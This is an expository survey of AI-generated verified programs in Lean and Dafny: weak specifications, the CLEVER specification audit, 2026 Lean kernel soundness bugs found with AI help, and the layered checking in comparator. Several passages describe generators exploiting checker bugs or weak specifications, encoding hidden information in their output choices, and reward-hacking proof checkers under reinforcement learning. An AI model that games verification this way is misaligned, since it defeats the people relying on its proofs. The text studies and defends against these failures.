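Amrollahi and colleagues made their derangement specification weak on purpose. People and AI systems also write weak specifications by accident, and a type checker can't detect this because it only checks that the program fits the specification and has no information about what the user wanted.

*SpecRL* (2026) describes the gap by comparing the set of input-output pairs a program produces with the set its specification permits. Verification shows that the specification permits every pair the program produces, but not that the specification rules out any others.

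### How a sorting specification can fail

Without its rearrangement condition, the sorting specification lets through a program that always returns the empty list. A contradictory precondition lets everything through. Suppose the person who writes the specification wants to exclude lists with exactly one element, but writes "and" (`∧`) where "or" (`∨`) belongs:

```lean
def sortVacuous (xs : List Nat)
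    (h : xs.length < 1 ∧ 1 < xs.length) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } :=
  ⟨[], False.elim (by omega)⟩
```

No list is both shorter and longer than one element, so the generator can derive `False` from `h`, and then anything else. The result type still contains both original conditions, so a reader who read only that type would see nothing wrong. But the function is useless because no caller can supply `h`.

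A specification can also be too strict. If it requires each element to be smaller than the next, no rearrangement of `[3, 1, 3]` qualifies. The generator can't complete the function, so the user gets no program rather than a wrong one.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give exact definitions for these cases. They count how many outputs a specification permits for each input that meets the precondition:

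| Class | Definition | Sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Some input meets the precondition, and every such input has exactly one permitted output | Sorted and a permutation |
| Weak | Some such input has more than one permitted output | Sorted only |
| Vacuous | No input meets the precondition | Length below 1 and above 1 |
| Infeasible | Some such input has no permitted output | Strictly increasing and a permutation |

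### A search function with several right answers

A weak specification is not always a mistake. *AlgoVeri* (2026) illustrates verified programs with linear search, where the returned index must contain the target value. With no further condition, the specification could look like this in Lean:

```lean
def find (xs : List Nat) (t : Nat) (h : t ∈ xs) :
    { i : Nat // xs[i]? = some t } := ...
```

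The condition `xs[i]? = some t` means that position `i` exists and holds `t`. If `t` is 7 and the list is `[7, 4, 7, 7]`, the function may return 0, 2 or 3. This specification is correct for a user who needs any occurrence of 7.

But the generator decides which index the function returns, and it could use this choice to encode information, as it could with the order of people of the same age. Even if the generator is honest, a caller might assume that the function returns the first match, and this could hold until someone replaces the program with a faster one that also passes. To rule this out, the specification can add that no earlier position holds the target: `∀ j, j < i → xs[j]? ≠ some t`.

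Silva and colleagues describe a similar case in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the broken program still passed verification.

### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER's tasks include hidden reference specifications, which people wrote from short English descriptions. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Alessandro Sosso, Akhil Arora and Bas Spitters checked all 161 of them with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

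Each agent wrote its own specification from the description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it failed, it had to report one of three reasons: it had not found a proof, the two specifications were different but defensible readings of the description, or at least one of them was wrong. It had to support either of the last two verdicts with an argument, such as an input on which the reference contradicts the description.

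The auditors combined the results of three rounds with Claude, the strongest agent, and inspected its reasoning by hand:

| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Claude proved a specification equivalent to the reference | 65 |
| The reference specification is faulty | 80 |
| A helper function that the specification uses is faulty | 1 |
| Both specifications are defensible, but they differ | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

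About half of the references were faulty. The auditors cautiously call them "arguably erroneous", but the evidence is strong. They compiled this table without using the verdicts of two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which between them found fault with 77 of the same 81 entries. The CLEVER team then reviewed and accepted every finding.

### What was wrong with the references

Five of the 80 references had two kinds of fault, so these counts add up to 85:

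| Fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The specification for an encryption task describes decryption |
| "And" in place of "if" | 15 | The specification demands a positive modulus instead of assuming one, so no program can meet it when the modulus is zero |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
| Missing requirement | 8 | The digits of a binary number don't have to be 0 or 1 |
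| "For all" covers impossible cases | 7 | A rule about digits has no case for zero, so no program can meet it |
| Rounding in natural-number arithmetic | 4 | Lean computes `3 - 5` as `0`, so a negative score becomes zero |
| Lookup outside a list or string | 4 | The first character of an empty string defaults to `A`, which counts as a vowel |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Zero has no digits under the definition, so it wrongly passes a test on digits |
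| Other | 10 | An existence claim is true for trivial reasons |

In 48 of the 80 references, a person had misjudged how Lean would interpret what they wrote. Missing brackets are easy to overlook. Suppose someone tries to specify a sorting function whose output `ys` must be a permutation of `xs` and, if `xs` is not empty, must be sorted:

```lean
Perm ys xs ∧ xs ≠ [] → Sorted ys
```

Lean groups "and" before "implies", so this means that if `ys` is a permutation of `xs` and `xs` is not empty, then `ys` is sorted. Any list that isn't a permutation of the input passes, so for the input `[3, 1]`, the program could return `[9, 2]`.

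Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faults. When Claude wrote programs for the reference specifications, it blamed the specification in 44 of the 81 flawed entries, but proved a program correct for 34 others. Those 34 included 13 of the 17 entries whose fault made the specification weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64. Weakened specifications, which are the most dangerous kind, are therefore the least likely to make a proof fail.

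### Why equivalence to a reference is not enough

The audit found three problems with CLEVER's equivalence test.

The generated and reference specifications can contain the same mistake. Three of the generated specifications that passed reproduced a fault in the reference, and two others used the same faulty helper function.

Two impossible specifications also count as equivalent, whatever they are about. CLEVER's theorem has this form, where `f` is a program, `x` is an input, and P and Q are the two specifications:

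> ∀ f, (∀ x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Q(f, x))

If no program can meet P on every input, and none can meet Q on every input, both sides are false for every `f` and the theorem holds. A faulty specification for sorting could therefore pass as equivalent to a faulty one for reversing a list. Claude proved two such equivalences. The auditors suggest comparing P and Q separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

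Finally, the test rejects good specifications. In its first two rounds, Claude wrote a valid specification for 77 of the 80 entries with sound references, but an equivalent one for only 61. One task is to find a root of a polynomial and return it as a fraction. Claude required an exact root, but the reference accepted an approximate one, although the description never mentioned approximation. In the third round, Claude wrote specifications for up to four readings of each of the 105 descriptions it had not yet matched under the improved instructions, and only 15 of the 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference.

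### Testing known inputs and outputs

A user who knows the right answer for a few inputs can test a specification without a program. *FormalizeWithTest*, a project that accompanies GasStationManager's proposal for safe coding AI, puts the expected output into the specification and tries to prove the resulting statement or its negation. For the input `[3, 1]`, the sorting specification becomes `Sorted [1, 3] ∧ Perm [1, 3] [3, 1]`, which Lean can prove. If Lean proves the negation of a test statement, either the specification or the expected output is wrong.

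In a small pilot, a language model translated programming-contest problems into 17 specifications that Lean could read. Ten passed their tests, one failed, and six remained undecided because the automatic tactics could neither prove nor disprove some cases.

Running the tests is faster than proving them, but Lean can't run every specification. `Perm`, for example, makes a claim about every natural number. An executable version could compare counts only for numbers that occur in either list. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each specification with an executable version and proves that the two agree.

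One study used AI models to write specifications and programs for 3,037 LeetCode problems, and kept only those that passed all their tests and a review by other language models. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed then revealed errors in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the mistake was in the original specification, which the tests never run. A proof of agreement can't detect a misunderstanding that both versions share, and expert reviewers later found nine such errors in a sample of 300 problems.

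### Trying wrong outputs

Testing a specification only on correct outputs can't show that it is too weak. `Sorted [1, 3]` is true, so a specification without the rearrangement condition would pass the test above. The tests also need wrong outputs that the specification should reject, such as the empty list.

*ATLAS* (2025) describes a system that tests Dafny specifications with wrong outputs, which it makes by flipping Boolean values, shifting numbers or swapping list elements. If Dafny can prove that an altered output still meets the specification, the specification is too weak. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a check of its Dafny benchmark using programs with constant or empty outputs. None passed verification in the 234 tasks where this check was possible.

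*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses random testing in Lean to check specifications. For each known input and output, the tool tries random outputs and small changes to the right one, and reports any other output that the specification accepts. In one example, a function should return `true` exactly when an array is a rotated copy of a sorted one. The draft specification required only that if the function returns `true`, the array has this property. The tool found that this specification always accepted `false`.

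Random testing also found problems in the reference specifications of two benchmarks. In Verina, it found 13 in nine minutes, and comparisons by an AI prover raised the total to 16 out of 189. In CLEVER, it found 18 problematic entries. Fourteen of these are among the 80 that the later audit judged faulty, so random testing missed the other 66.

Two of the other four, both for functions that select certain elements from a list, show that testers can disagree about what counts as a fault. Their reference specifications don't fix the order of the result, which Feng and colleagues counted as a weakness and the auditors considered a defensible reading. Like the search function's specification, these specifications permit several outputs, and only checking the description or asking the user can settle whether that is acceptable.

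Tests also miss mistakes on inputs they don't cover. Feng and colleagues' own system produced three specifications that wrongly restricted the output in unusual cases, and no test covered those cases. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that, for a set of 110 Dafny programs, the tests did expose every known defect. Adding tests that were supposed to fail helped in a few edge cases.

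### Proving that the answer is unique

If a task has only one right answer for each input, a proof can rule out every alternative at once. For sorting, the theorem would be:

```lean
theorem sort_unique (xs ys zs : List Nat)
    (hy : Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs)
    (hz : Sorted zs ∧ Perm zs xs) : ys = zs := ...
```

Without the `Perm` conditions, this would be false, since `[]` and `[0]` are both sorted.

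Silva and colleagues apply this idea to Dafny. Their tool first tries to prove that any two outputs the specification permits for the same input are equal. If that fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered programs that still pass verification, and runs them on random inputs. If one gives a different result from the original, the altered program and the input together prove that the specification is weak. Dafny can recheck this evidence.

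One function was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap was too large, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The original program returned 462 for one ladder. An altered program that always returned 0 also met the specification.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 Dafny functions from two benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically, and compared the results with the benchmarks' own labels. In VeriEquivBench, a language model wrote the specifications. Among files with a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak (70.2%). This figure may exaggerate how often models write weak specifications, because the researchers had excluded programs that Dafny couldn't verify, and weak specifications are easier to meet. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, people had assigned the labels, and only 19 of the 185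 specifications they called strong were weak.

A specification can permit exactly one output for each input and still be wrong, as when it requires a sorting function to return its input unchanged. Silva and colleagues found a case in Dafny-Synthesis where a specification determined a single result that didn't match the description. A vacuous specification also passes the uniqueness test, because no input satisfies its precondition. Their tool therefore checks whether Dafny can derive a contradiction from the precondition, though Dafny may fail to find one that exists.

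### Human review

Someone who knows what the program is for can catch mistakes that tests and uniqueness proofs miss. Experts who reviewed Wang and colleagues' sample of 300 problems found errors in 21, although all 300 had passed the tests and the language models' review. Later attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more.

People also overlook mistakes, and half of CLEVER's human-written references were faulty. Reviewers do better with concrete examples, and Feng and colleagues recommend showing them a list of accepted inputs and outputs alongside the formal definitions. A reader who missed the brackets in the faulty sorting specification would notice that it accepts `[9, 2]` as a sorted version of `[3, 1]`.

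### Can careless formal work be trusted?

A valid proof may be about the wrong thing. Suppose a company asks an AI system to verify a complicated sorting routine in Python. The system might write a simpler version in Lean and prove that version correct. The kernel would accept the proof, but any bugs in the complicated parts of the Python code would remain. Tools that compare the proved statement with the requested one don't help if the requested statement was itself about the Lean version.

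Developers can avoid this by writing the program in Lean from the start, so that the proof is about the program itself rather than a copy. This doesn't fix the specification, however. The CLEVER audit found that half of CLEVER's references were faulty, even though its programs are written in Lean. For existing software, a copy is often unavoidable, but developers can run the original and the copy on the same inputs to look for differences.

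Another defence of verification is that a short specification, such as the one for sorting, is easier to review than the code. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. Even a short specification can be wrong, and a single missing pair of brackets can make it worthless. The audit found that people got half of CLEVER's specifications wrong, although they are short and the tasks are small exercises.

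The audit also partly supports the defenders. The agents could back up their verdicts with specific arguments and counterexamples, which the CLEVER team found convincing. For 159 of the 161 entries, the agents themselves judged at least one of Claude's specifications to be valid. The auditors also think that random testing and an AI reviewer could catch most of the 48 mistakes in using Lean while people are still writing the specification. Mistakes about meaning are harder to catch automatically. A specification that describes decryption instead of encryption is consistent and permits a single answer, so to catch the mistake the user has to supply at least one message with its correct encrypted form.

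## Bugs found in proof checkers, and the defences against them

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. A generator that can use one to prove `False` can get any program accepted, even if the specification is perfect.

In early 2026, a researcher using Anthropic's model Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq. The developers' earlier list of critical bugs, published for version 8.20, covers stable releases since version 8.0 and begins with bugs that were then unfixed. In one of them, both the kernel and a separate checking program accept something incorrect.

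### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check the values of certain definitions for stray variables. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file, such as a tactic. A malicious metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

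The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

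Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the history in his *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The kernel was missing a check on nested inductive types, a bug that also affected Lean4Lean. The mistake was in the code, not in Lean's theory, and ordinary Lean source could not trigger it because the elaborator performs the missing check.

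Nanoda did not have this bug, but it accepted Kumar's file because of another, which Jeremy Chen had already reported. The current version of nanoda contained a fix, but the version that accepted the file was a week old. The file therefore depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

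People noticed the false proof quickly because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention. A false proof that an obscure library function meets its specification would look like thousands of others. A security notice from Openwall (2026) compares the danger to an attack on a software supply chain, because a project that imports a malicious Lean package may pass its false results on to everyone who depends on it.

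### The bugs that followed

Version 4.33.0, released on August 10, included the two July fixes and several more. The release notes (Lean, 2026) list five soundness bugs and a change for a possible sixth. Three of the five did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's tool for checking submissions from untrusted authors. The other two affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda. One was the nested-type bug from July, and the other was in the code that recognizes when a universe is really `Prop`.

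Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs after using the company's internal models to attack the Lean kernel. All three bugs required deliberately constructed input. The notes for Lean version 4.34.0, from September 14, describe them (Lean, 2026).

- **Remembered equalities.** The kernel stored earlier answers about definitional equality and combined them to answer new questions. Because Lean's equality test misses some valid equalities, the answer to a question could depend on what the kernel had checked before. These inconsistent answers led the kernel to accept a faulty definition.
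- **Recognizing propositions.** When the kernel couldn't work out whether something was a proposition, it treated it as data instead of rejecting it. This disabled the rule that stops programs from reading data out of proofs.
- **Memory management.** Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, counts how many references to an object are in use. The counter could overflow and corrupt memory, including the kernel's.

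Developers had already fixed the first two in an earlier point release. The notes also describe new precautions. The kernel now checks more of the definitions it generates, and it limits the size of the numbers it calculates so that a short proof can't fill the computer's memory. Lean also requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes code that Lean's developers did not write.

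A false proof can also be marked as correct without a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The security company found the cause, a flaw in a low-level function that extracts substrings, while testing a method of code review with GPT-5.6. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

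### Four levels of checking

Lean's official guide to validating proofs describes four checks, each stronger than the last. It distinguishes honest submissions, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or compromise the system. The guide treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. This is sensible even if the generator has no harmful aims, because the receiver can't tell how the generator got its proof accepted.

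When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks next to it. The marks rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem, a `sorry` in its own text, and a tactic that built a wrong term by accident. They also show that Lean has finished checking the proof. But they appear even if the theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is `sorry`, so a generator could get them for `sort_correct` by proving it from two lemmas that it left unproved.

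**Listing the axioms.** A command prints every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems:

```lean
#print axioms sort_correct
```

The list of axioms that a proof depends on should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms (propositional extensionality, choice, and an axiom about quotients). It will also include the axiom behind `sorry` if any lemma uses `sorry`, and any axiom that the generator declared, such as the assumption that the empty list is a permutation of every list.

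The list also shows whether a proof relied on the output of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Up to version 4.28, all such proofs depended on a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, the standard tactics have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results the proof assumes. External checkers can't verify these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

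A receiver may want to allow an extra axiom, for example to use a known theorem that nobody has formalized. Jason Rute, writing on the Lean community's chat server in December 2025, didn't rule this out, but warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". For a program with an ordinary specification, it's simplest to allow only the three standard axioms.

**Replaying the stored proofs.** The first two checks happen in a Lean session that has already run the submission's code. A metaprogram in the submission could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool `lean4checker` catches this by reading the compiled files and running everything in them through the kernel again. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks accepted theorems, for instance when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. The `--fresh` option rechecks imported libraries too. Without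 it, the user can save time by having the tool assume that some files are correct.

This check has two weaknesses. The tool assumes that the compiled files have a valid format, but an attacker could craft a file that doesn't. The receiver also has to build the project before replaying it, and the build runs the submission's code. If that code takes over the computer, no later check on the same machine can be trusted. SafeVerify also depends on a safe build.

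**Comparator.** The strongest check separates the submission's code from the code that judges it:

1. The receiver writes the theorem statement in a trusted file called the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which keeps its code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof term in a fixed data format.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported data has the right format and that the proved statement matches the challenge.
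5. It checks the proof again with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both.

A generator that deleted the `Perm` condition to make its proof easier would fail at step 4. A metaprogram that interfered with Lean during the build would achieve little, because only the exported data leaves the sandbox. When the guide was written, comparator supported two checkers, the official kernel and nanoda. Users could run others by hand from the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that collects independent kernels.

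According to the guide, this level should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes, and unaligned AI. That is hard to reconcile with the guide classifying all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The first three checks are not enough for a user who wants to rely on a generator's program without reading it, because all three depend on some degree of honesty.

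### What the user still has to assume

The guide lists the assumptions that remain after comparator has accepted a proof:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all of the checkers at once.
- The statement in the challenge file is correct and doesn't mislead its reader.

Carneiro's relative consistency proof supports the first assumption, although it was for Lean 3. No checker can establish the last assumption, which is the subject of specification audits. Comparator is also relatively new, and in December 2025 Rute described it as at best in beta. A receiver who uses it depends on it for the build, the export and the comparison.

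The July case shows that the fourth assumption needs to be broader. Both checkers accepted the same false proof, each because of a different bug. The user has to assume that no single submission can exploit bugs in all the checkers, even if the bugs are different.

### Do independent checkers fail independently?

De Moura's answer to soundness bugs is to have many kernels. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 include a promise of more independent kernels and more testing (Lean, 2026). Slides that Lean published in June 2026 list nanobruijn, another checker in Rust, beside the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. According to the slides, disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

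The record partly supports this. Here is how three checkers fared with four of the 2026 bugs:

| Bug | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types | Affected | Not affected, but an old version accepted the Collatz file through another bug | Affected |
| Remembered equalities | Affected | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| Recognizing propositions | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
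| Memory management | Affected | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

An up-to-date nanoda would have protected the user from three of the four bugs. But both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the false proof that used the bug about propositions, according to Lean's notes for the point release. Separately written checkers can contain the same mistake, perhaps because their programmers follow the same description of the theory or study the same existing kernel.

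Even when two checkers have unrelated bugs, using both protects much more against accidents than against attacks. If an honest generator produces a faulty proof by mistake, the proof is extremely unlikely to trigger a bug in each checker by chance. But an attacker who knows of one bug in each checker can try to build a proof that exploits both.

Suppose that on a given day, each of two checkers has a 20% chance of containing a bug that an attacker knows how to use. If the bugs occur independently, the chance that both contain one is

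> 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%. These numbers are made up, and the attacker might not manage to combine the two bugs. But a 4% chance is much larger than the chance that a random mistake would fool both checkers. A third checker would reduce it to 0.8%. Shared mistakes make the real reduction smaller.

De Moura reasonably concludes in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two bugs in two programs, but he adds that users need current versions of both. The person who ran the old nanoda had two kernels and was still exposed to a bug that nanoda's author had already fixed. The July case doesn't support de Moura's claim, in an interview with The Peterman Post, that people can check Lean proofs and get "absolute assurance they are correct". He was more realistic when he said "This is going to keep happening" after the Collatz file, as quoted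 by Openwall.

Independent kernels can differ in what they report as well as in their code. In January 2026, Bailey wrote on the Lean community's chat server that he had made nanoda check that every theorem is a proposition. He was also working on a stricter rule against duplicate names and an option, on by default, to print the axioms a proof used. This option would let a receiver compare nanoda's list of axioms with Lean's.

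### Should the kernel be smaller?

Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz file in a Machine Logic post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He objects to how much the kernels of systems such as Lean have to do. He stresses that he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and for computing with recursive functions. HOL Light's kernel has neither, and is only about 500 lines long. Code outside the kernel constructs recursive functions and data types from simpler ideas, and proves the facts needed about them. If this code contains a mistake, the kernel rejects the faulty proof, whereas the same mistake inside a kernel can make a false statement provable.

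The Lean bugs of 2026 give Paulson's argument some support. The July bug was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types, and version 4.33 fixed a second soundness bug in the same area. If that code had been outside the kernel, neither bug could have produced a proof of `False`. But a smaller kernel wouldn't have prevented the memory bug, which was in the runtime that the kernel runs on. HOL Light also depends on the compiler and runtime of the language it is written in.

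Moving inductive types out of the kernel would make proofs with dependent types longer. If the kernel couldn't compute with recursive functions, even the fact that `Sorted (sort [])` equals `True` would need a written proof. Van den Berg and den Besten show that explicit conversions can replace this computation.

Isabelle and HOL Light also follow the LCF approach, so they don't have to store their proofs. But stored proofs are useful when a checker turns out to have a bug. A receiver who kept the proofs of all accepted programs can recheck them with the corrected kernel to find out whether any relied on the bug. Without stored proofs, the receiver would have to run the original proof scripts again.

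### Ordinary faults, unusual attackers

One could also see these bugs as ordinary engineering faults. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that Lean is vulnerable to attack because its developers haven't put enough effort into preventing it, not because of any fundamental difficulty. The commenter's main example is that Lean can run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, a problem that Comparator's sandbox addresses.

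The bugs mostly fit this view. They were missing checks, a badly designed cache and an overflowing counter, all familiar kinds of programming error. None showed that Lean's theory is inconsistent, and the developers could fix each one without changing what counts as a valid proof. They have also added checks that may stop bugs nobody has found yet.

Ordinary bugs usually cause trouble only when someone happens to run into them. For years, almost everyone who used Lean wanted a correct proof, so a bug that needed strange input could go unnoticed. AI systems can search for such input deliberately and with little effort. It is good that OpenAI reported the bugs to Lean's developers, but its three reports also show that its internal models could find several ways past a kernel that people had used for years.

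A generator might learn to exploit bugs without anyone intending it. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI systems to write Lean proofs, rewarding them whenever the checker accepts their output. A proof that exploits a soundness bug earns the same reward as a real one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet on whether AI-generated Lean proofs will exploit such bugs. Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, bets that they will, because reinforcement learning has often produced models that cheat. He adds that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI was looking for all of the bugs it found.

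As a precaution, a receiver can restrict what a generator may submit. The LessWrong commenter reads AI-written Lean code to check that it doesn't define its own elaborators, and writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. A receiver could go further and accept only ordinary source code without metaprograms, so that Lean's own elaborator has to build every definition. This would have blocked the July bugs and the three that OpenAI reported, since all of them needed input that ordinary source doesn't produce. It would also exclude some honest submissions, because generators sometimes write their own tactics for long proofs, but they could still use those tactics privately and submit the resulting proof in full.

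## Reports from verified software in use

Even a kernel with no bugs only checks a term. Running the program also requires a compiler that turns the term into machine code, a runtime that manages memory, and usually code that reads files or uses a network. Researchers have tested and attacked several verified programs with these components included. The most detailed recent case is lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in early 2026.

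### What the lean-zip theorem says

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. In a March talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described it as proved "For every possible input". One of its main theorems looks like this in simplified form:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
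```

Data smaller than one gigabyte (1024³ bytes), compressed at any level, always decompresses to the original. In a version that Lean presented in June, the caller chooses the size limit instead.

This theorem alone doesn't require `compress` to make anything smaller, or to use zlib's format. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_ : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

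def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data
```

lean-zip does compress data. It passed a test suite, and it has further proofs about the compression format and its checksums. But the round-trip theorem also leaves open what happens when `decompress` receives a file that `compress` didn't produce, and an attacker would send exactly such a file.

### 105 million test runs

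kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with an AI agent based on Claude. The main method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. kirancodes first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library. An agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

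The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, decompression and the extraction of several kinds of archive. It also used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, four inputs crashed the program because of two underlying faults.

The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the compressed size of each file in it, and lean-zip passed this number to the operation that reads from disk without checking it. A 156-byte archive could record a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), which made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such an archive to bring down a service that unpacks uploaded files. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the size of the archive.

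No theorem covered the archive reader. A specification could have ruled out the crash by requiring the reader to return an error whenever a file's stated size exceeds the number of bytes left in the archive. The bug supports Shreyas Srinivas's objection about programs that read files.

### An overflow in Lean's runtime

The second fault was in Lean itself. To store a byte array with room for n bytes, Lean's runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an archive gave the largest possible size, the sum was

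> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which became 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed the read operation to copy up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Attackers can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program.

Every version of Lean 4 had this fault, so other programs were also at risk if an outsider could choose how many bytes they tried to read. Lean (2026) reports a fix in version 4.29.1, released on April 14, which makes an oversized request cause an out-of-memory error. The developers also added checks to other code that reserves memory, so that a similar mistake would crash the program instead of corrupting its data.

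The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. If an overflow overwrites data that a proved function is using, the function can return a wrong result even though its theorem is true. The theorem describes a mathematical function, and the definitions it uses don't model the computer's memory.

Lean translates a program into C, and a C compiler turns that into machine code. A mistake in either step could change what a proved function does, and the correctness proofs for erasure don't cover Lean's own compiler.

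Neither fault contradicts any of lean-zip's theorems, although the report's title suggests that a proof failed. A server crash is still a problem for the operator, whichever part of the program was proved.

### How much credit the proofs deserve

The agent found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip. kirancodes considers this the more remarkable result, since such errors have troubled zlib for decades. But it is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for these proofs, because ordinary Lean code can't write outside an array, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about it. The agent, which hadn't seen the theorems, credited Lean's type system and its rules for recursion.

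To find out what the proofs added, someone would have to run the same tests on an unverified Lean version of zlib. The tests would also have to check for wrong output, because a decompressor can change a byte without crashing.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

kirancodes compares lean-zip with the verified C compiler CompCert. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside compilers that had no such proof. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

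"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing, during which the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. CompCert compiled some of their test programs to wrong code because of mistakes in the part of its front end that was unverified at the time. The front end reads the C source. They found optimization errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer find wrong code in its development version.

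Another CompCert fault was in the specification. On PowerPC processors, some instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler could produce instructions with offsets that didn't fit, even though its proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler, a separate program that converts instructions into binary form, rejected them.

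A proof about generated machine code therefore needs correct models of both the processor and the source language. This also limits how much a verified compiler could help Lean users. CompCert could in principle replace the unverified C compiler, but its proof would not cover Lean's runtime or the translation from Lean into C.

### Faults around verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree even when messages get lost or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They reviewed and tested the code, and found 16 bugs:

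| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. But the proofs relied on assumptions about the connecting code, which was unproved. For example, a Verdi server that crashed while updating its saved state could lose data, because the code that wrote to disk did not behave as the proof required.

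One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. One of the tool bugs could make a crash of the automatic prover count as a successful verification.

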